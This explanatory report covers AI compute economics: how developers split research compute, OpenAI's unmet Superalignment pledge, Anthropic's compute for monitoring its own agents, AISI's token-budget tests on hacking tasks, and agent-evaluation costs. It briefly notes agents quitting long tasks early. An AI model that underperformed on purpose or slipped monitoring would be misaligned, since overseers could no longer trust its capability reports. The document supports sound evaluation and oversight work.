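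Only about $500 million of that $5 billion seems to have gone into the *final training runs*, the computations that produced the models OpenAI released, according to Epoch. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. A developer needs many of these experiments because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and it is better to learn this before committing tens of thousands of chips for months.

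Most of the $500 million depends on GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying all the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying all the high ends gives almost $1.2 billion. GPT-4o, the model most people used that year, needed perhaps 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $14 to $70 million at $2 an hour and a realistic speed for an H100. Even if GPT-4.5 did cost $1.2 billion, final runs would still account for only about a quarter of the $5 billion. Epoch's two-year assumption matters less, since assuming one year or three would change the share from 10 per cent to about 12 or 8.

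In 2025 OpenAI split its compute spending about evenly between research and serving customers. Research compute cost around $8 billion, up from $5 billion, while spending on inference rose more than fourfold, so roughly two-thirds of the increase went to serving customers. OpenAI's researchers had more compute than ever, but they now had to share the company's chips with a much larger customer business.

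### The same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai

Final training runs also took up a minority of research compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, so the pattern was not unique to OpenAI in 2024 (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Both companies had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million. Final runs made up 22.6 per cent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI.

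The research bills come from the companies' own filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They started from the number of operations each model needed:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $13.5 million on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Denain and Wu consider 15 to 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour plausible for ordinary training, so the same run could cost from about $7 million to $34 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of such values to get their ranges. For reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error,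 their main text and appendix give different utilisation ranges, so their estimates for that stage are harder to check.

MiniMax's higher share for final training runs depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 per cent, which is too low because the research bill still includes the experiments used to develop them. Z.ai's disclosed bill covers only computing services it bought from others. If it also used its own machines for research, its share for final runs was probably lower than 12.3 per cent.

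All these percentages are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a large final training run, because teams stop to fix bugs or decide what to try next. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

Companies behind the frontier should in principle need fewer experiments, since they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. It still seems fairly safe to conclude that most research compute goes into something other than the released model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

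An outside evaluator with unlimited tokens for a released model would still be examining the result of perhaps a tenth of the developer's research spending. Outsiders can't examine abandoned experiments or unreleased models unless the company chooses to share them.

### What a chip-hour is worth to the developer

While a chip is running a safety experiment or an outsider's test, it can't serve a customer or try out a new training method. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the *opportunity cost*. For a developer with more work than its chips can handle, this can be higher than the rent on the chip.

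OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate. At the end of 2025 about 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving customers, and annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion:

$20 billion ÷ (870,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2.60 per chip-hour.

Chips that serve free users bring in little revenue, so those that serve paying customers must earn more than this average. If OpenAI lent an outside evaluator 1,000 H100-equivalents for two weeks, it would give up just under $900,000 in revenue at the average rate. That is a lot of money to an evaluator, but the loan would take only about 0.1 per cent of the chips OpenAI had for research. Giving a fifth of the whole fleet to safety work would be a much larger commitment.

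The cost of a test also varies from hour to hour. Friar writes that capacity sometimes exceeds usage, and at those times a test costs the company little beyond electricity. She also says that OpenAI trains its best models on premium hardware and handles much of its routine traffic on cheaper machines, so chips that one team gives up may not suit another.

Compute shortages have also hurt OpenAI's own products. Its video app, Sora, reached the top of Apple's App Store soon after launching in September 2025, but six months after the launch OpenAI announced that it would close the app. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says the company wanted the chips for coding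 and business products built on its next model. A licensing deal with Disney, reportedly worth $1 billion, also collapsed. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

Compute can't have been the only reason OpenAI closed Sora. Users had lost interest, copyright holders were complaining, and Anthropic was winning the programmers OpenAI wanted. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, from October 2026, describes the closure as part of a wider cut to side projects that used a lot of server capacity. OpenAI planned to bring Sora back within months, which suggests that the closure was a choice about priorities and that OpenAI could have chosen differently.

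Friar told Bloomberg in April 2026 that if anything was slowing OpenAI down, it was a lack of compute, not a lack of demand, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Hits Core Targets Despite Stretch Goals*. A finance chief has reason to prefer that explanation, because weak demand would worry investors more. But OpenAI lost business by closing Sora and later pausing sign-ups, which makes her account easier to believe.

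### The 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team, over the next four years, 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work.

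Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with it. The team had to compete for computing power in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra chips, called "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. The team published one prominent study, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage ruled out its more ambitious ideas.

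Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in the company if they spoke openly, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A team member told a similar story in OODA Loop, saying that OpenAI had often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. It seems well established that the team got far less than it expected.

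The reasons are less clear. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and lost his influence once Altman returned. But one said the team had struggled to get compute from the start. OpenAI also paused sign-ups that month because it couldn't serve its customers, so office politics, demand from paying users, or both may have left the team short of compute.

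Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. One source told Kahn that nobody explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 compute in each of the four years, or 5 per cent in each, or almost all of it in the last. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. If that is close to what it had "secured" in July, a fifth would be around 21,000. Renting that many at $2 an hour would have cost about $370 million a year, or 7 per cent of OpenAI's research compute bill for 2024. By the end of 2025, the same 21,000 would have been barely 1 per cent of OpenAI's compute. These figures are too low if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

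Even on the generous reading, the commitment would quite soon have taken only a small share of OpenAI's computing power. It would have been hard to meet in the first year, when OpenAI had few chips and the team was asking for them.

That summer, a group of US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to meet the 20 per cent commitment and, if it wasn't meeting it, what percentage it was devoting to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). In a reply signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, OpenAI said it would continue to uphold its promise to give 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

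The team for which OpenAI had made the pledge no longer existed, and "safety-related research" is a much broader category than controlling superhuman AI. It could include testing a product before launch, which OpenAI might have done anyway. But a fifth of all computing resources, taken literally, would have been nearly 350,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about seventeen times a fifth of what the company had in 2023. Without a definition and a published count, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it has met either version of the pledge.

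Anthropic has since published a figure for a different activity, safety monitoring. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September 2026 the company said it dedicated 6 to 12 per cent of its computing resources to this monitoring, depending on the task. It had a lot to monitor, with about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering inside the company at any given time. But "depending on the task" suggests that the percentage may be the extra compute needed to watch each task, not a share of all the company's computing. Monitoring one's own agents is also different from researching how to make future models safe and from letting outsiders test them. No large developer appears to have published an independently checked figure for any of these three activities.

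### Compute beyond the five developers

Epoch estimates that the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If that is right, a developer that wanted more chips for safety research could have rented them, so the internal rationing seems odd.

The later estimates in the table broadly support this. The five central figures add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the world total if 16 million were running. If slow installation meant only 12 million were running, the share would be 51 per cent. But slow installation would also have left Google and Meta with fewer working chips, so the combined share of the five would probably still be less than half.

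Financially, the objection is a good one. A company that could plan to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 could have afforded another 21,000 H100-equivalents for a research team. The objection is weaker over a few weeks, because most other chips were already under contract or in use by their owners, so OpenAI couldn't rent them as soon as a product became popular.

Epoch AI also expects leading developers to have less room to expand their share of the world's compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of it and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chipmakers and builders could add capacity. To sustain the quadrupling, the industry would have to repeatedly more than double its annual investment, starting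 from around $1 trillion. Epoch doesn't predict a sudden halt, because even flat spending would keep adding better chips.

Epoch calls the example naive, and 80 per cent looks too high. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it themselves, so the two developers in the example could reach 80 per cent only if their rivals rented them many chips. Google and SpaceX already rent some to Anthropic. A smaller rise would still affect outsiders, because universities and small evaluators run open-weight models on rented servers, which are part of the compute that the big developers don't yet use.

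## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets

Evaluators usually limit how long an agent can work on a task by setting a *token budget*, a cap on the tokens it may use in one attempt. A low cap saves money, but an agent that fails under it might have succeeded with a few more steps. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much the cap affects agents' success, first on hacking tasks and then on software, mathematics, medicine and academic questions.

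### A curve instead of a score

If a task takes 80 steps and the cap stops the agent after 50, it fails however capable the model is. The result therefore depends on the budget B:

S(B) = attempts that succeed within B tokens ÷ all attempts

The success rate S(B) can't fall as the token budget B grows, because an attempt that succeeds after 3 million tokens also counts as a success at 10 million. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its limit or the scaffold (the software that gives it tools and memory) may handle long histories badly.

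Testers can use the same runs to measure success at different token budgets. They can let an agent use up to 50 million tokens, record when it succeeds, and count any success after 2.5 million as a failure at that lower cap. METR (2026) points out that this matches a run actually capped at 2.5 million only if the agent would behave the same way under both caps. An agent that knew it had few tokens might hurry and skip its checks, so this method may slightly underestimate success at low budgets.

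Many published scores come without a stated token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind much of AISI's work, reviewed 61 sources that described tests on seven benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens can use them on one attempt or on ten attempts of 5 million each. In a long attempt the agent can build on its earlier work, while a new attempt lets it start over if its first idea was bad.

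Ten short attempts can't always replace a long one. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to solve a particular task varies fairly little between runs. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 5 million each will probably all fail.

McFadyen and colleagues split each benchmark's largest token budget across ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions, the average score rose from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and some of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

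This way of counting makes sense only if someone can recognise the right answer among ten. A programmer can do so by running the tests, and a hacker by seeing whether the break-in worked, but a patient with ten different diagnoses has no similar way to tell which is right.

According to *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents doing automated research in one long session at first improve faster than repeated independent attempts would, but fall behind them as the session grows. An agent that has chosen to stop also tends to stop again if the tester restarts it from the same conversation. METR's researchers report a similar pattern on a set of machine-learning tasks in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post on the personal blog joelbkr. Single attempts levelled off, but the best result from a growing number of attempts kept improving well after the researchers expected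 it to stop.

### Fifty million tokens for one attempt

AISI published its first results in March 2026 with Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests on models released in or before November 2025. Each organisation used some of its own private tasks. AISI's were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the agent must break into a deliberately flawed system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. Finding the text proves success, so nobody has to judge an answer's quality.

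AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the agents condense their history as they worked, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Budgets in the field were usually 10 to 50 times smaller.

Older and newer models both solved more tasks with a larger token budget, but the newer ones gained more. Agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in the 71-task version of the suite that McFadyen and colleagues describe.

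Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. At that rate, reaching 50 per cent would take another 3.7 doublings, for a total of about 660 million tokens per attempt.

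Jorgensen and colleagues explain the smooth line by looking at individual tasks. An agent almost never solves a given task below a certain budget and usually solves it when the budget is well above that threshold. The threshold varies by task, so the average success rate over many tasks climbs steadily even though each task's curve is steep. A tester can extend the average line with some confidence but can't tell from it which task the next model will solve. This is a serious gap if one of the unsolved tasks is much more dangerous than the others.

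AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate each success rate precisely. It also couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

### The bill for a full suite

The average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI's full evaluation, as Jorgensen and colleagues describe it, has 107 tasks with five runs each:

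- at the average cost: 107 × 5 × $10 = $5,350 per model
- if every run cost $60: 107 × 5 × $60 = $32,100 per model

The $10 average comes from the March study's smaller set of tasks, so the full suite could cost more or less. Testing ten models would cost about $53,500 at that average. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 a run.

Fifty million tokens for $60 works out at $1.20 per million, which is surprisingly low. At Claude Opus 4.1's input price of $15 per million, the same run would cost at least $750. Newer models can be cheaper, but caching probably explains most of the gap. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, which includes most of an agent's history. A tester whose software keeps rewriting that history could lose the discount and pay several times as much.

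A government institute can easily afford $5,350. The doctoral student with $2,000 could pay for about 200 of the 535 runs, so she would have to cut tasks, repeats or tokens. Cutting tokens may be reasonable if she only wants to compare models, since Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations using 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each. If that means 20 runs on each task, their method uses 20 million tokens per task instead of 250 million. But runs that short won't show whether a model can finish a task that needs 40 million tokens.

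### From two hours to fourteen

AISI then extended the tests to other subjects. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 per cent on two software benchmarks. Performance on mathematics and academic tasks rose by about 22 per cent, although the budget for Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million tokens.

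The technical paper reports a smaller gain for software because it measures from the top of the range of token budgets that published tests already use. Its figures are averages over six models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
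| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3* |

*On HealthBench's own point scale.

Most of the 25 per cent gain on software seems to come from token budgets that the more generous public tests already allow. Stopping at 1 million tokens misses much of the gain, but testing up to the longest published limits misses about one percentage point. The FrontierMath gain is less certain than it looks because AISI used only twelve problems, so each one changes the score by more than eight percentage points.

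The effect on hacking tasks was much larger. AISI measures a model's *80 per cent time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. AISI estimates the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 80 per cent. At the frontier, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

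Progress also looked faster at the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget. If that rate applied to the same models, horizons at the larger budget would double every 2.9 months, growing about seventeenfold a year instead of sixfold. The comparison is rough because the 4.7-month figure goes back to late 2024.

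The 14-hour estimate is probably very uncertain. According to another AISI post quoted by METR, models succeed so often without the 2.5-million-token cap that a time horizon can't be calculated. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate depends on the few long tasks it still fails. The low cap is therefore still useful for comparing strong models, as long as readers don't treat the result as the limit of what a model can do.

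### Why the longest tasks fail first

An agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each step, and rereads the whole history each time, can take 49 steps under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues' software summarises the history when it passes 130,000 tokens, which this agent would reach after 65 steps, having used 4.3 million tokens in total. If the summary took up no room, the agent could repeat this cycle between eleven and twelve times under a cap of 50 million tokens, taking about 750 steps. Either cap therefore allows a full attempt at a 30-step task, but only the higher cap allows one at a 300-step task.

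AISI found the same pattern in real runs. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, it plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed against the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that would take a person longer tended to need more tokens, although the points were widely scattered. Using only the successful run with the fewest tokens removes much of the waste in individual runs, but it leaves out tasks that no agent solved. If the original token caps were too low for some long tasks, the true relationship could be steeper.

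The clearest example is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 2.5 million tokens would have recorded no completions, even though some models can finish the attack with a larger budget.

The time people take to complete a task is only a rough measure of its difficulty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that METR averages only the times of people who completed a task, which makes hard tasks look shorter. For tasks that no one in the sample completed, METR uses a forecast of the time.

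### Checking the power law

AISI says that the tokens an agent needs rise "in proportion" to human time. A footnote describes a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, and says that a minute-long task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. It doesn't say whether the exponent applies to human time or to tokens:

tokens = c × time^a, or time = c × tokens^a

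The difference is large. Suppose a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens and a working week has 40 hours.

| Relationship | One hour | One week |
|---|---|---|
| tokens ∝ time^0.7 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| tokens ∝ time (exponent 1.0 either way) | 300,000 | 12 million |
| time ∝ tokens^0.7 | 1.7 million | 340 million |
| AISI's examples | millions | billions |

AISI's examples come close to fitting only if the time horizon scales with the number of tokens raised to a power near 0.7. Even then, a working week comes out at hundreds of millions of tokens. The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, also fits this relationship better than simple proportion, which would predict 6 million tokens when the real minimum was at least 30 million. When AISI raised the token budget twentyfold, the frontier time horizon rose only sevenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.65.

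Other research is divided on whether the number of tokens a model needs grows faster than the time a person needs. *Think Fast* (2026) found that tasks ten times as long for a person took a model about fifteen times as many reasoning tokens. This means human time grew as tokens to the power 0.85, which is inside AISI's range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that on a set of mathematical programming puzzles, the tokens GPT-5.4 generated per correct answer grew more slowly than human time, as time to the power 0.64.

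The puzzle study counted only generated text, while AISI's totals include everything an agent rereads. The study also left out problems that the model solved less than half the time, which probably removed some that needed the most tokens. The only five fits in which tokens grew faster than human time came from agents, as one would expect if rereading contributes to that growth. But *Think Fast* found faster growth in reasoning tokens alone, so rereading can't fully explain it.

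The exponent is still uncertain. AISI lists the work behind its fit as forthcoming, and McFadyen and colleagues define a task's difficulty by how often models solve it, not by how long it takes a person. An evaluator planning a week-long test could need 12 million tokens or several hundred million, depending on which exponent is right.

### Where extra tokens do little

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and a model answering a clinical question has little to check its answer against. McFadyen and colleagues do not call this a hard limit, because they tried only one scaffold and used another AI model to grade the answers.

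On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added an average of 15.5 points when the software told models whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when it didn't. That feedback isn't available for questions nobody has answered yet. Even the 8.3 figure may overstate the gain, because the main analysis gave credit for any correct submission, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer.

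Agents can also stall on ordinary computer work. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in everyday software, extra tokens mostly helped agents make partial progress. None of the models compared finished any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

AISI noted in March that METR's results suggested the gains might not continue for all software tasks. In their blog post, METR's researchers say they expect many benchmark scores to rise with more tokens, especially on large projects that an agent can split into parts, but they don't yet know where the limits are. They also mention a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to improve a small model, but several agents quit after two to four hours. A larger budget would not help those agents unless the tester also got them to keep working.

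AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite, although it hasn't yet published the details. An evaluator who tests a new model only on the tasks its predecessor failed would miss these declines.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off for models from every period, but that newer models can make use of more tokens before it does, so a token budget that was generous for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

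### Cost per success

Irregular suggests judging a budget by its *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at a hard task and, to keep the sums simple, every attempt uses its full budget:

- $2 each, 1 success: $200 per success
- $10 each, 20 successes: $50 per success
- $50 each, 30 successes: about $167 per success

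The cost per success is lowest at an intermediate token budget, because almost every attempt fails with a very small budget, while with a very large one the tester keeps paying for agents that made a fatal mistake long ago. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their own data on difficult challenges, and AISI proposes using it to choose a budget.

That works well for a customer who wants cheap results, but it is less suitable for a safety test. In the example, a tester who stops at $10 records a 20 per cent success rate and never sees that the model can reach 30 per cent. An attacker who needs to get into one valuable network might pay $167 or far more.

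Cost per success is still a better measure than token price. In the robot-control tests in *OpenRUA* (2026), the cost per success ranged from $11.20 to $93.30 across three models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the cheapest tokens but not the lowest cost per success. Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason more at each turn lowered the average cost of an episode from $11.80 to $10.00.

### How large a budget is large enough

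AISI is trying to define a *minimum informative budget*, the point at which extra tokens stop revealing harder tasks that a model can solve. McFadyen and colleagues use a related rule for the overall score. They measure how much it rises when the budget goes from half the maximum to the full maximum, then convert this to a rate per tenfold increase:

rate = (score at maximum − score at half) ÷ log₁₀ 2

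If the rate is below one percentage point, they treat the curve as nearly flat. By this rule, all ten models they compared on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

The rule is very sensitive, though, because one lucky run can move a model from "nearly flat" to "still improving". Five runs on each of 71 tasks make 355 attempts. One extra success in the second half of the budget raises the score by 0.28 points and gives a rate of 0.94, just under the threshold. Two such successes give a rate of 1.9, well above it.

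To show that a token budget is large enough, a tester has to exceed it and find nothing new. AISI hopes to use runs with small budgets to forecast results at large ones, which would help smaller evaluators most. But if newly solvable tasks are as hard to predict as Jorgensen and colleagues found, forecasts may work better for average scores than for the rare successes that worry governments.

### What a real user would spend

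METR's researchers suggest two stopping points for a test. Testers who want to know the limit of a model's ability should continue until its performance levels off. Those who care about cost can stop once the agent's run has cost more than a person would charge for the same work.

Even AISI's large budget is modest compared with an expert's fee for a long task. If an expert charges $100 an hour, a 14-hour task costs $1,400. At AISI's highest cost per token, a cap of 2.5 million tokens comes to $3, about 0.2 per cent of that fee, and a cap of 50 million comes to $60, about 4 per cent. For a one-minute task, however, the expert would charge about $1.67, so a $60 budget would be far too large.

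A budget that grows with the length of the task would avoid this mismatch. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that, up to a point, agents use more tokens on longer tasks because there is more work to do, and their cost stays a constant share of the human cost. Beyond that point, they need more and more compute for each improvement. If human work cost $100 an hour and evaluators allowed an agent 10 per cent of the human cost, it would get $10 for a one-hour task and $200 for The Last Ones, which would take a human 20 hours.

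METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

Customers and attackers will spend different amounts. A bank that plans to spend $5 on each routine task learns little from a $60 test, but a well-funded intelligence service could run thousands of $60 attempts against one target. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results at both small and large budgets, to show what people with little money and well-resourced groups could each do.

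The answer will change within a model's working life as prices fall. At AISI's highest cost per token, the 660 million tokens in the earlier example would cost about $790 per attempt. If the cost of hacking tasks fell ninefold each year, the slowest rate Cottier estimates, the same result would cost less than $90 a year later.

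## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what independent testing costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents run by a team at Princeton University, lists a dollar cost next to each leading score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 9 models on 9 benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The agents made 21,730 attempts, each a single agent trying a single task, at a total cost of about $40,000.

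That is only $1.84 per attempt. The total grows because a tester pays for several quantities multiplied together:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

On the project's website, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $1,351 to work once through 50 software-repair tasks, or $27 per task. At the model's input price of $15 per million tokens, $27 pays for 1.8 million tokens:

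50 × 1 × 1.8 million × $15 per million = $1,350.

The agent used fewer than 90 million tokens, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. HAL also left out this agent's caching discounts, so the true bill was smaller. The cost depends heavily on the price per token, and 90 million input tokens would have cost $9 on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Checking the bill

According to the Hugging Face article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the $40,000 paid for testing 81 combinations of model and benchmark once each. The paper, however, counts 186 runs, where a run is one agent working through a whole benchmark, and analyses 142 of them. There are more than 81 runs because the team tested several models at two levels of reasoning effort and tried more than one scaffold on some benchmarks. The number of attempts is consistent with these extra runs, since eight of the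 nine benchmarks have 1,084 tasks in total, and nine models trying each of those tasks once would make fewer than 10,000 attempts.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a cost of $46,000 for 242 runs. The article cites this as an independent reproduction of HAL's cost, but Ndzomga is one of HAL's authors and took the figures from HAL's own records, which had grown since the HAL paper. The averages are fairly close, at $215 per run in the HAL paper and $190 in Ndzomga's, but they come from the same data.

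The team published logs containing 2.5 billion tokens. If those were all the tokens used, the average price would be $16 per million. That is higher than the input price of even Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the set, and agents' tokens are mostly input. The published total probably leaves out much of the text that agents reread, so it would be a poor basis for planning a budget.

### Why one attempt isn't enough

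Most of HAL's results come from a single attempt at each task, because Kapoor and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat them. On the 50 software tasks, each task is worth two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72 per cent with high reasoning effort and 68 per cent without it, a difference of two tasks. If an agent had a 70 per cent chance on every task, luck alone would typically move its score by

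√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

Eight attempts per task would reduce this to 2.3 points. Four would reduce it to 3.2 points for half the money.

Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is. Suppose agents A and B both score 60 per cent on a set of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 60 tasks, while agent B has a 60 per cent chance of solving each of the 100. A company could safely give agent A those 60 tasks. Agent B would solve a given task eight times in a row less than 2 per cent of the time.

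*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If the tester makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The tester then averages this over all the tasks. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts, the estimated chance of two successes in two attempts is 15 ÷ 28, or 54 per cent. The formula needs at least k attempts, so a tester who wants to know how often an agent succeeds eight times out of eight has to pay for eight.

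Repeated attempts can give a very different picture from a single score. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that GPT-4o scored 61 per cent on τ-bench's retail tasks with one attempt, but 25 per cent when it had to succeed on all eight. On *CORE-Bench* (2024), one of HAL's nine benchmarks, the same model fell from 22 to 9 per cent over three attempts. *IDA-Bench* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 fell from 25 to 5 per cent over three attempts at data-analysis tasks. The researchers' budget allowed them to measure this for only two models.

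Newer models can be much more consistent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt and 47.5 per cent on all 20. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, the second figure would have been about 0.03 per cent, so it must solve a large share of the tasks almost every time. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 11 per cent every time.

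The Hugging Face article multiplies HAL's bill by eight to estimate what a statistically credible version would cost:

$40,000 × 8 = $320,000.

That would mean 173,840 attempts. The study by Li and colleagues needed even more, 182,520, but most of its authors work at Microsoft or were interns there. HAL's team instead stopped adding new models to the leaderboard to concentrate on reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They also reran tasks with broken tools, rearranged data and reworded instructions, each adding to the cost. They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although the models they tested are older than Opus 5. Their consistency measure gives full marks to an agent that always fails, so readers need the accuracy score beside it.

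HAL faced caps on API spending as well as a limited budget. Anthropic's default cap was $5,000 a month, even for its highest customer tier, and larger tests needed special approval. Eight attempts by Opus 4.1 at the 50 software tasks would have cost about $10,800, more than twice the monthly cap.

### Tests with a floor price

Some tests require the agent to train other models, which takes chips as well as tokens. The Hugging Face article estimates the cost of several such tests. The last column below shows these estimates multiplied by eight.

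| Test | What the system does | One evaluation | Eight evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers 165 questions using web search and other tools | $8–2,829 | up to $22,600 |
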